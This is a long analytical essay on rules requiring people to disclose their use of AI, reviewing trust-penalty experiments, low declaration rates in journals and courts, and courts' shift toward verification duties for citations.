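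People's trust in a doctor's decision can depend on what the AI did and when the doctor saw its suggestion. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. Some read that AI had highlighted features in images of their retina, and others that it had also suggested a diagnosis. Trust in the doctor's decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 with highlighting alone and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. In a second experiment with 570 people, this gap appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together, but not when the doctor reached an independent judgment before seeing the suggestion.

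Participants said they were afraid a mistaken AI would sway the doctor, which is a sensible worry. A doctor who has already formed an opinion is better able to notice the mistake.

This result seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that mentioning human review doesn't help. But Schaffernak and colleagues compared two uses of AI with each other, so there may still have been some penalty compared with a doctor who used no AI. Their participants also read a description of what the doctor did, whereas "a person reviewed this" is a claim by someone with a reason to make it. A tax adviser could write that they had read the rulings before asking AI for an analysis, but this would help only if clients believed it.

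### How the prospect of a label changes the work

People may also work differently when they expect their work to be labeled. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, participants made pictures with an image generator under different disclosure rules. When they expected a label saying that AI was involved, most left the creative work to the AI, fearing that viewers would not recognize their own contribution. Viewers noticed that these pictures reflected less human creativity, whether or not they saw the label.

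The remote workers in Almog's experiment did the opposite, relying less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it. The results may differ because these workers could improve their image by using less AI, whereas a plain label is the same however much the person contributed.

If advisers react like the people making pictures, a rule that requires only the words "AI assisted" could lead them to check less. But unlike the picture-makers, advisers are liable for errors, which gives them another reason to check.

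### Prejudice or a sound inference

Some disclosure penalties are reasonable. In the made-up example at the start, 4% of unaided tax opinions and 6% of AI-assisted ones contain serious errors. If a serious error costs the client $10,000, the extra two percentage points cost $200 on average, so a client who reads "AI used" is right to value the opinion $200 less.

In the same example, only 2.5% of the AI-assisted opinions that someone checked contain a serious error, so a client who knew about the checking should pay $150 more for one than for an unaided opinion. A label that discloses only that AI was used penalizes careful advisers for the carelessness of others, even if no client is prejudiced against AI, and gives them a reason not to disclose.

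The experiments can't show how much of the measured penalty is reasonable in this sense, because none of them compares it with how often AI-assisted work is wrong. Some do rule out particular explanations for the penalty.

- The emoji counters had all answered correctly, and their mistakes would have cost the participants nothing anyway. Participants who rated a worker as lazier destroyed more of the bonus, so they seem to have been punishing a lack of effort. They were right that the AI saved effort. Whether that makes a correct answer worth less is a moral question, and a client who wants a correct tax opinion has little reason to care, unless the adviser bills by the hour.
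- Acar's engineers could read the code for themselves. Good code written with AI is weaker evidence of its author's own skill, so they could reasonably have lowered their estimate of a colleague's competence somewhat. But AI use says no more about a woman's skill than about a man's, which makes the larger penalty for women look like prejudice.
- Yang's managers inferred that AI had saved time. That is usually true, but it was false in their case.
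- The people who read doctors' advertisements found a doctor less empathetic if AI handled the administration. It is hard to see why that would follow, since less paperwork could leave more time for patients.

A disclosure mandate benefits recipients if they draw sound conclusions from the information, even though users dislike it. If recipients are prejudiced, the mandate mostly takes money and reputation away from people who did nothing wrong, and discourages them from using a tool that might improve the work.

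### Whether the penalty will fade

The main argument that the penalty will fade is that some people penalize AI use less than others. In the emoji experiment, participants who regularly used AI themselves increased their punishment less steeply as AI use rose. Reif's hiring managers preferred candidates whose AI habits matched their own. In the study mentioned earlier, code reviewers who were used to AI imposed no detectable penalty.

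Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people first notice that using AI is unusual, which makes them doubt the user's commitment and sincerity. These doubts may not arise once AI use is normal. The data from the warehouse experiment fit this sequence, but the researchers measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so the order remains a hypothesis. In an article for the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

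Other results suggest that this distrust will last, at least in medicine. Ober reports that disclosing AI use reduced trust in the user even among people who knew AI well and used it frequently. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, the distrust was consistent across age, gender, education and political party, and trust was highest when a doctor explicitly renounced AI.

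In November 2025, ten months after the first advertisement study, Reis, Choi and colleagues showed new advertisements to 1,030 American adults (*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 2026). People were still less willing to see a doctor who used AI for diagnosis and treatment. They would also pay less for a consultation, travel less far and wait less time for an appointment. The penalty was larger among people under 45, who are presumably more familiar with AI. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

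The gap in willingness to make an appointment works out at about 0.56 standard deviations in the November study, compared with 0.40 for diagnostic AI in the January study. The January study compared doctors who used AI with doctors who didn't mention it, while the November study compared them with doctors who said they never used it. Saying they never use AI may earn doctors extra trust, so the larger gap doesn't mean that attitudes hardened.

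Comparing regular users of AI with other people can't answer the question either, because people who already liked AI may have been more likely to start using it. Researchers would need to repeat an experiment with the same wording over several years.

Evidence that AI does a job better could also shrink the penalty. According to *Inspired or entitled?*, as AI becomes standard practice, a colleague's use of it reveals less about them, and people also respond to what the AI-assisted work achieves. Yang and colleagues found a hint of this among managers who knew which briefs involved ChatGPT and didn't discount the analysts' effort. The more experienced of these managers rated the AI-assisted briefs higher. But that finding rests on only 58 ratings, and the emoji counters lost money even though the AI's answers were all correct.

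The penalty for declaring AI use will probably fade first where people can see results, such as code that runs or emails that get replies, and last in high-stakes work.

### Strangers, small sums and prominent labels

Nearly all of these experiments asked people to judge strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effects might be weaker when the evaluator knows the person. A client who has used the same tax adviser for ten years has better evidence about the adviser than a one-line disclosure of AI use. If the effects are weaker for known advisers, a disclosure mandate would favor established firms, because new firms have no such history with clients and would bear more of the penalty.

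The stakes were also small or imaginary. Participants in the emoji experiment risked 40 pence, and nobody had to see the doctors in the advertisements. What people say about trust may not match what they do. In the eye-doctor experiments, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the doctor's decision but did not significantly change whether people said they would follow the advice. Real patients, who could lose their sight, might also react more strongly than participants did.

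Experimenters also make sure that people see the disclosure. Reis and colleagues kept each advertisement on the screen for 20 seconds before asking any questions, and still excluded 14% of the people they recruited for failing at least one check at the end. Including them made virtually no difference to the results. Clients would probably learn less from a line in the small print of an engagement letter, and lose less trust in the adviser.

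None of these experiments measured whether disclosure protects anyone from bad work. To test that, researchers could plant a false citation in some tax opinions, disclose AI use to half of the readers, and count how many in each group found it.

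## How often AI use is declared in research, freelance work and online markets

The experiments suggest that admitting to AI use puts people at a disadvantage, so most users can be expected to keep quiet unless readers treat silence as an admission. Journals, freelancers and online marketplaces provide evidence of what people do when their careers and income are at stake.

Most of this evidence shows only how much work carries a declaration of AI use. If a share u of papers involved AI and a share h of those papers declare it, the declaration rate is u × h. A rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of authors used AI and all of them declared it, or that every author used it and only a fifth declared it. Researchers don't observe u directly, so they estimate it from surveys or from the wording of the papers. Any figure for how many people hide their AI use depends on one of those estimates.

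### Seventy-six papers out of 75,000

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals. As of January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and the rest had no identifiable policy. Yet of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

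The rules seem to have made little difference. AI use grew as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, but 70% of the journals had one, so this is roughly what one would expect if the policies had no effect. He and Bu suggest that policies may be leading some researchers to declare their use, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that their analysis can't establish this. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so they could not compare papers from before and after.

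### Estimating the use that nobody declares

The simplest way to look for undeclared AI writing is to count the words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve" and "underscore". Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, counted 31 such words in engineering journal abstracts. In 2025 they appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words, compared with 27.0 projected from the trend before ChatGPT. Four equally formal words that chatbots are not known to favor appeared less often than projected, so engineers had not just started to write more formally. Word counts can't show how many articles involved AI, because a few heavy users could raise the total as much as many light ones.

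He and Bu's main method treats published writing as a mixture of human and AI text. In a made-up example, a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 20 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 4.8 of every 1,000 sentences in a year's papers, AI wrote about 20% of the sentences in those papers (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8). The real calculation uses many words at once. With a similar method, Liang (2025) estimated that AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers.

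These figures measure the share of text that came from AI, not the share of papers that used it. He and Bu's ratio of 40 to one implies that about 17% of the content in early 2025 came from AI. That could mean that 17% of authors had AI write everything, or that half of them had it write a third.

Other detectors judge one document at a time. Developers train them on human and AI writing to estimate how likely a new text is to be AI-generated. Researchers can then test a detector on papers written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, where nearly every flag must be a mistake.

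The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) did this with manuscripts submitted to its 10 journals. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports that AACR's detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT, an error rate of 0.22%. It flagged 2,749 of the 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024, or 23%. At the earlier error rate, only about 26 of those would be mistakes. The seven detectors that mislabeled many essays by non-native speakers in 2023 had far higher error rates. If AACR's detector had the same bias, it should have flagged many of the older abstracts too, since the journals also receive work from outside English-speaking countries.

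The association requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% did so. That rate is low, but it may still be far higher than the one in 40 in the other study. The comparison is rough because the studies used different detectors and covered different fields, but it suggests that requiring a statement at submission works better than putting a sentence in the author guidelines.

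After the association's journals prohibited AI in peer review in late 2023, the number of flagged reviews fell, then began rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall as more than 50%, but their counts, 46 and 34, show a fall of 26%.

Detection was less reliable at *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal that also has a disclosure policy. For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195, and only six of those disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. In the months before ChatGPT, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles. If its error rate was 1% throughout, about 70 of the 195 flags were mistakes. Only six of the remaining 125 articles, or 5%, disclosed AI use, so at that error rate false alarms would not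 explain most of the missing disclosures.

The detector also seems to miss a lot of AI use. It flagged only six of the fifteen articles that disclosed AI help with the writing, though the other nine may have fallen below its threshold of 10% AI-generated text.

### Vague rules, small uses and concealment

He and Bu's figure of 76 is probably too low, because they searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections. The second most common place for journals to request a statement on AI use is a separate section before the references, and a few journals collect it only in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers never see it. Some authors who seem to be hiding AI use may therefore have declared it.

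Other authors may think that the rule doesn't apply to them. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) notes that many journals require disclosure if AI helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript, but not if it checked grammar or spelling. An author who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar and accepts its smoother sentences could honestly describe this as either editing or a grammar check. According to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, the publisher Sage requires authors to disclose generative tools such as ChatGPT but not assistive ones such as Grammarly, so whether they have to disclose a correction can depend on which program made it.

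According to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, the association requires authors to describe in detail any use of AI to produce new text, but has different terms for using AI to revise or translate their own text. The association's detector can't tell these uses apart, so some of the authors it flagged may have believed they were following the rules.

Even so, many authors conceal AI use. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers. Among those in mid-career, 17% said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to. People tend to under-report behavior that others disapprove of, so the true share is probably higher than 17%.

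Authors also choose which uses to admit. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that they seemed more likely to disclose copyediting than text generation. Unraveling should start with the least embarrassing uses, but declarations are so rare that readers may never notice a missing one, and the process stops. The same paper argues that if declarations were compulsory, a missing one would stand out.

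### Where authors disclose more

AI disclosure is much more common in some fields than in the journals He and Bu studied. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports the highest rates, which come from two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR. The ophthalmology figure comes from *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of a single journal.

| Setting | Period | Share that disclosed AI use |
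|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, writing help only | January to March 2025 | 0.43% |
| Engineering articles, writing help only | 2025 | 3.7% |
| One ophthalmology journal, writing help only | January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| Economics working papers, any use | July to October 2026 | 21% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2026 | 64% |

Fourie puts the rate of declared AI use in economics at 0.45% in the first half of 2023, 3% in the second half of 2024 and 11% in the first half of 2026. The rate then nearly doubled within months.

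Disclosure rates differ between economists and other researchers partly because the studies count different types of AI use. In the first half of 2025, 6.2% of the economics working papers disclosed AI use, compared with 0.43% of papers in the journals He and Bu studied at the start of that year. But about four in five of the economists' disclosures concern coding, data or analysis, and about 15% mention only writing. If that 15% share held in early 2025, about 0.9% of working papers disclosed AI use for writing alone, which is much closer to the journals' rate.

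Economists may find it easier to admit that AI cleaned their data than that it wrote their introduction, though some admit both. The acknowledgments in Fourie's own paper state that one AI system drafted the text, a second edited it and a third helped with the code.

The importance of coding also makes detectors a poor test of compliance. Among 13,713 working papers, 992 disclosed AI use and a detector flagged 1,139, but only 137 were in both groups. If disclosure and detection were unrelated, the overlap would be about 82 papers. A detector can't pick up the use of AI to clean a dataset, and an author whose paper is flagged for polished prose may not think the polishing worth mentioning.

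Publishers' rules also affect disclosure. Four in five of the engineering disclosures came from one publisher, which asks authors for a separate declaration. Such rules may also influence the working papers, since economists often write them with a journal in mind. About a third of the disclosures that mention only writing resemble a publisher's standard wording, compared with about a tenth of all disclosures, though Fourie cautions that this does not prove copying.

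Between early 2023 and late 2026, the share of papers declaring AI use rose from 0.55% to 18% in the National Bureau of Economic Research's series, and from 1.25% to 25% among economics papers on the preprint server arXiv. No single outlet's rule can explain a rise in two such different places. Disclosure may be becoming normal among economists, as each statement makes the next less embarrassing, or economists may be no more candid than before and just use AI more. We can't tell from these data whether use, candor or both increased.

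The publisher Wiley reported that 84% of 2,430 researchers surveyed in August 2025 used AI tools in their work, up from 57% a year earlier. If 84% of economics papers involved AI in late 2026, about a quarter of the economists who used it disclosed it.

Frequent disclosure also does not guarantee that readers learn much. Mohapatra and Pruthi analyzed 13,867 statements from the two computer science conferences and found an identical statement in 95 submissions. The most commonly disclosed uses were polishing text and editing code. The 109 researchers in their survey thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated synthetic data, helped to develop a theory or proposed a hypothesis, and when a person had supervised it only loosely. They also expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP statements did not do so. The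 major computing societies require disclosure without specifying what details to include. Authors have responded with standard phrases, much as auditors did when regulators asked them to describe the hardest parts of an audit.

### Freelancers who wait for the question

Freelancers have more contact with the people who rely on their work than scientists do, but most still don't volunteer that they used AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* reports interviews with 41 freelancers. Sixteen said they disclosed AI use only if a client asked, nine mentioned it while reassuring clients about their own role, eight decided case by case, five were open from the start, and three avoided disclosing it at all. Those who wait to be asked typically answer in broad terms, such as saying they used AI "as a helper".

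In follow-up surveys of 100 other freelancers and 145 clients, 26% of clients expected workers to bring up AI use themselves, but only 9% of workers said they would. Most thought AI use too ordinary to mention, rather than being afraid to disclose it, and 64% believed that clients could recognize it most of the time. One took a client's lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were less sure, rating their own ability to spot AI at 3.1 out of 5. Unraveling requires clients to draw the right conclusion from silence, and the freelancers assumed that clients were already doing so, but many were not.

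The researchers also asked clients for their AI policies and showed them to another 100 freelancers. The policies tended to encourage disclosure where clients needed it least. When clients allowed AI for some tasks, about half of the workers thought they would have to disclose any use without being asked, though most of those clients considered this unnecessary. When a client banned AI, workers often saw a reason not to disclose their use, because doing so would confirm that they had broken the rule. Clients and freelancers also disagreed about what counted as "minor" use. All the clients considered generating ideas a major use, but many freelancers thought it minor if AI only helped with early brainstorming.

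The researchers recorded what people said they would do and did not observe any actual jobs. Still, the answers suggest that an easy first step for the owner buying a tax opinion is to ask specifically whether AI found the rulings and who read them.

### Open-source projects

Open-source software projects accept code from strangers, which reviewers can read and test. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and added those of 36 other well-known projects and organizations. Of these 281 policies, 48.8% required contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% explicitly did not require it, and the rest did not mention disclosure. Only about one in eight popular projects had any AI policy, so roughly 6% of popular projects required disclosure.

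More of the policies, 67.3%, required a high level of human involvement, such as having a person review, understand or test the code, and 43.4% required the contributor to remain accountable for it. Maintainers, the people who run these projects, seem more concerned with checking than with labels, even though adding a label takes a contributor almost no effort. This is because many of them receive a stream of AI-generated code that looks plausible but turns out to be worthless, and reviewing it takes up volunteers' time. A label could warn them to look closely, but they would still have to review the code.

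Software projects that require disclosure differ on its form. Some coding agents automatically add a line to each contribution naming the agent as a co-author, which lets the developer make AI use visible without relying on the user's honesty. Some projects forbid that line, while others require contributors to credit the AI in a different format. Hora and colleagues studied the rules but not whether contributors followed them, so their figures don't measure how many contributors disclose AI use.

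### Kickstarter's compulsory declaration

Kickstarter is a crowdfunding site where people pledge money to unfinished projects. From August 29, 2023, it required creators to declare whether and how they had used AI, in a public section of the project's page. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after the rule took effect. They classed a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a term from a long list, and they used the other projects to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Funding for the two groups had followed similar trends before the rule.

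After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less than this comparison predicted and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. A project that would otherwise have raised a typical $1,700 would have raised about $1,020, which is a large penalty for disclosure. The penalty would also mean that backers had not been assuming that projects used AI when they didn't say, because if they had, a declaration would have told them little.

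However, the rule may not have caused all of the drop. The list of terms identifies projects that mention AI, and backers could already read those mentions before the rule. A project that mentioned AI only to promise that it had used none could also match. The list classed about 15% of all projects as AI-related, which would be about 3,100 of the 20,514 that ended after the change, but creators declared AI use in only 1,220. Most of the projects that the rule supposedly affected therefore had no declaration. If backers were tiring of AI products in general that year, or if the creators of the best AI projects went elsewhere, the resulting drop would also look like an effect of the rule.

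The wording of a declaration also mattered. Projects that relied heavily on AI or gave gushing explanations lost more, while those with specific or personal explanations lost less. Creators chose their own wording, so better creators may have written better explanations. Wang and Liang therefore varied the text of real declarations in four online experiments and found the same pattern. Specific explanations made creators seem more competent and eased suspicion that they were exaggerating what their AI could do. The detailed disclosures in Prajod's news experiment had the opposite effect on subscriptions, possibly because those readers could already see the finished article, while a Kickstarter backer has to judge from the page whether the creator can deliver.

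### An art platform that labeled work automatically

In *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a digital art platform that first required creators to label AI-made work, and later began checking files for information about how they were made and applying labels automatically. They compared behavior just before and just after each change. This method is good at finding sudden jumps, but it can't rule out that something else happening at the same time caused them.

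The labeling requirement at first reduced evasion by creators. Evasion rose again after automatic detection began, because the detection followed predictable rules and creators adapted to them. Meanwhile, unlabeled works attracted more engagement and sales. Buyers seem to have concluded that on a platform that labeled AI art, unlabeled works were more likely to have been made by humans.

In the two-type example, automatic labels can increase the gain from hiding AI use. A user gains $200 × (1 − s) by hiding it, where s is the share of work without a disclosure that clients believe involved AI. If the labels lead clients to lower that estimate from 60% to 25%, the gain rises from $80 to $150. Detection can offset this by making hiding riskier, but only for people who don't know how to avoid detection. Buyers' greater trust in unlabeled work benefits human artists as well as anyone who evades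 the label.

Detection could still have reduced the total amount of undeclared AI art if the careless creators it caught outnumbered the careful evaders it attracted. But a platform or regulator that relies on detection would do better to add unpredictable spot checks and avoid promising buyers that unlabelled work is human-made.

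## Court filings, where disclosure rules compete with verification rules

Judges have applied both disclosure mandates and verification duties to the same kind of work, so courts are the best place to compare the two. Courts also suit verification duties, because a lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes in a brief, the judge can punish whoever signed it, and anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The company owner with a tax opinion has none of these advantages.

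### Orders after the first invented cases

In 2023, lawyers in a New York federal case, *Mata v. Avianca*, admitted filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Judges elsewhere soon began issuing standing orders, which set rules for every case before a particular judge. Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania required anyone who had used AI "in any way" to prepare a filing to disclose it and certify that every citation was accurate, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Federal Judge Issues a Standing Order* reported. A Hawaii judge's order covered only generative AI but also required filers to name the tool, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*.

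The orders differed in what they covered, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) showed by comparing several of them. Judge Cole required disclosure of any AI tool used for research or drafting, while Judge Stephen Vaden's order applied only to text drafted with generative AI. Judge Michael Newman of Ohio banned AI except for information from legal search engines. A lawyer who used a chatbot to find cases but wrote the brief unaided would have had to disclose this to Judge Cole but not to Judge Vaden, and would have broken Judge Newman's rule.

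The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a running count of court rules and rulings on AI in its *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. It has 943 entries about using AI to draft filings, 52 about research and 16 about privilege or evidence. Courts imposed consequences on lawyers or law firms in 194 entries and on parties in 154. Because an entry can fall into several categories and the count mixes rules with rulings, these figures show where judges have encountered AI but not how many disclosure rules are in force.

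### Canada's missing declarations

The Federal Court of Canada announced in late 2023 that anyone filing AI-generated material had to declare it, and repeated the requirement in a 2024 practice direction. Chief Justice Paul Crampton later said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 contained a declaration, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. That is about one in 8,000, far below the rate in academic journals. The court received more than 24,000 immigration filings that year, so the 28,000 probably counts cases, not documents, which would make the rate per document even lower.

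Crampton suggested that lawyers weren't using AI, didn't know about the rule, or were ignoring it. The first explanation is hard to believe. Crampton told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who is using AI. Conference attendees may be keener on AI than most lawyers, and some may not use it for court documents. But if only one filing in ten had contained AI-generated text, lawyers would have owed the court about 2,800 declarations.

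In June 2025, an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for not declaring AI use, the court's first such order. In October, Crampton said the court would not hesitate to impose larger costs or begin contempt proceedings. Very few lawyers had declared AI use by then, almost two years after the first notice.

The $100 case shows why the disclosure rule is hard to enforce. The court discovered the AI use because the lawyer had cited two cases that didn't exist. A lawyer who uses AI and checks every citation leaves no such evidence, so the chance of discovery is close to zero and no realistic penalty would deter lawyers from hiding AI use. The court can catch only lawyers who also failed to verify their work, and it could have punished them for the false citations alone.

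The Canadian rule requires nothing from lawyers who don't use AI, so a filing without a declaration is ambiguous. Some American judges have closed this gap. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), issued by Judge Nina Wang, requires every filing to state whether generative AI was used and everyone who helped draft it to sign. A judge in Orlando imposed a similar duty in May 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Lawyers who hide AI use from these judges have to sign a false statement, which should deter them much more than having to leave out a form. Comparing the number of certificates that disclose AI use with Canada's three or four declarations would show how much difference this makes.

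### Why New York left disclosure out

New York chose not to require disclosure of AI use in court papers. The New York courts' Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence explained why in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). Anyone who signs a court paper in New York already certifies that it contains no false statements of material fact and no frivolous legal arguments, and lawyers also have a professional duty not to mislead a judge. Both duties apply whatever tool produced the text. The committee argued that if the signer has reviewed the paper properly, there is no reason to make them disclose that AI helped draft it.

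The committee also looked at the effects of disclosure rules in the federal courts, where lawyers had to keep track of inconsistent orders, many of them vague or too broad. It thought these orders might discourage people from using tools that save time and money. It rejected bans on AI partly because so much software now includes AI that people can use it without knowing.

The resulting rule, Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026. It does not require disclosure, according to LexBlog, which reprinted the model rule that judges may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it and ensure it contains no fictitious cases or other fictitious material. Signing the paper certifies that they did. The policy against disclosure applies only at filing, so a judge who later finds a suspicious citation can presumably still ask where it came from.

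The committee's draft covered generative AI, but the final version covers AI tools in general. In a disclosure rule, that change would have left lawyers unsure whether a search engine counted. It matters much less in a verification rule, because lawyers have to check their citations whichever tools they use.

New York's argument is weak because it assumes that the signer has reviewed the paper. The lawyers who filed invented cases had signed their briefs too, and the committee itself called reports of such filings "surprisingly persistent". It responded that people seldom break the duty deliberately and many don't realize that AI can invent cases, so the model rule warns them.

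Ignorance doesn't explain every unverified AI-drafted filing. In October 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma found that a pattern of such filings in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025) "was not inadvertent". The filings broke both the general federal rule on signing and the judge's own guidelines, which required disclosure and certification. Neither the rule nor the guidelines had prevented the filings, and the general rule was enough to punish them.

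### Florida replaces one kind of rule with the other

Miami-Dade County's courts adopted an order in January 2026 that required filers to disclose AI use and certify that they had verified every fact and citation. Judges could strike a filing or hold someone in contempt for not disclosing (Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida, *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*, 2026). Benjamin's *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, a county judge's guide for local lawyers, gives the rule of thumb that filers should disclose tools that create new content but not tools that check or reformat existing material.

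The order lasted only months. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court's *Representations by Signers of Filings* barred the state's lower courts from requiring disclosure or certification of AI use, starting June 15. The court called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork. Everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and a judge can respond to a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal.

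Federal courts in Florida don't have to follow the state's rule, so a lawyer in Orlando may have to file an AI certificate in one courthouse but not in another. In Texas, the federal Northern District still requires a notice of AI use under its own heading on the first page of a brief, as Yeary (2026) describes, and the judge can ask which parts AI prepared. An order from the Eastern District, which FindLaw reproduces, requires lawyers to identify each AI tool they used.

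Illinois's supreme court has a policy that pleadings should not have to disclose AI use, and several courts have adopted verification rules. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a responsible person to verify any text that AI produced or modified. Connecticut's judges also required verification of AI-generated evidence and threatened sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

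### What verification does better, and what it costs to enforce

The main advantage of a verification duty is that a breach is easy to prove. A judge who can't find a cited case knows that nobody checked it, without needing an AI detector or a confession. The duty also covers citation errors that a tired junior colleague makes without AI. And when every signer makes the same promise, as in Florida, the promise doesn't show who used AI, so it brings no disclosure penalty and gives nobody a reason to give up a useful tool.

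A judge finds out that a lawyer broke a verification rule only when the unchecked work is wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lawyer saves $500 worth of time by not checking an AI draft, that one unchecked draft in five contains an invented case, and that somebody notices half of these. The lawyer gets caught one time in ten, so the penalty has to be at least $5,000 to make checking worthwhile. If better models cut the share of drafts with an invented case to one in fifty, the lawyer gets caught one time in a hundred and the penalty has to be $50,000. If the penalty stayed the same, more lawyers would probably skip the check, though fewer errors would get through.

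Actual fines have been much smaller. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 for citing nonexistent cases in an appeal of her own case against an airline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). The court also referred her to the state's disciplinary authorities, which may worry a lawyer more than the fine.

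In November the Tenth Circuit went further, publishing a rule that requires lawyers and people without lawyers to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. From January 1, 2027, the court can respond to violations by treating the affected argument as abandoned, striking the document, dismissing the appeal, or imposing fines and the opponent's legal fees, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Unlike a fixed fine, the loss of an argument is a heavier penalty when more is at stake, but it can also fall on a client who did nothing wrong.

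The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, conceded to Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which relayed the interview, described the September draft as applying to documents prepared with AI. If only AI users have to file the certificate, filing it reveals to the court and the opponent that AI was involved. The verification rule is then also a disclosure rule, and a careful lawyer who fears the stigma of using AI has a reason to omit the certificate. Florida avoided this problem by requiring the same promise from everyone.

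Verification also leaves some concerns unaddressed, such as confidentiality, because checking citations doesn't protect client secrets already entered into a public chatbot. According to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026), the Arkansas Supreme Court has warned lawyers that entering confidential information into AI tools may break their professional duties.

### What disclosure offers a judge or an opponent

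Crampton argues for disclosure because lawyers usually assume that a case cited by another lawyer exists and that the brief describes it accurately. An opponent who knows that AI produced or translated the text can check its citations and any evidence more carefully. Crampton also argues that visible vigilance helps maintain public confidence in the courts.

Disclosure directs scrutiny best when AI use is uncommon and honestly reported, and court filings seem to meet neither condition. When one filing in 8,000 carries a declaration, an opponent who checks only the declared filings will miss nearly all of the AI-assisted ones and may trust undeclared filings too much. If everyone complied and most briefs involved AI, declarations would do little to show which briefs to check.

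Deterrence is a better argument for disclosure. A lawyer who has to sign a separate statement about AI is reminded, when filing, that AI invents cases. New York's model rule is meant to give the same reminder, but a lawyer can sign a brief without thinking about a rule on a judge's website. The benefit comes from having to stop and sign something specific, so a certificate like Florida's, set out in plain words above the signature, could probably provide it without mentioning AI.

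Critics object first that disclosure rules discourage the use of AI even where it would help. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* argued in 2023 that standing orders on generative AI might curtail its use whether or not judges intended it. Experiments on disclosed AI use support this concern, but none tested judges, who may care more about whether a citation is real than whether AI produced it.

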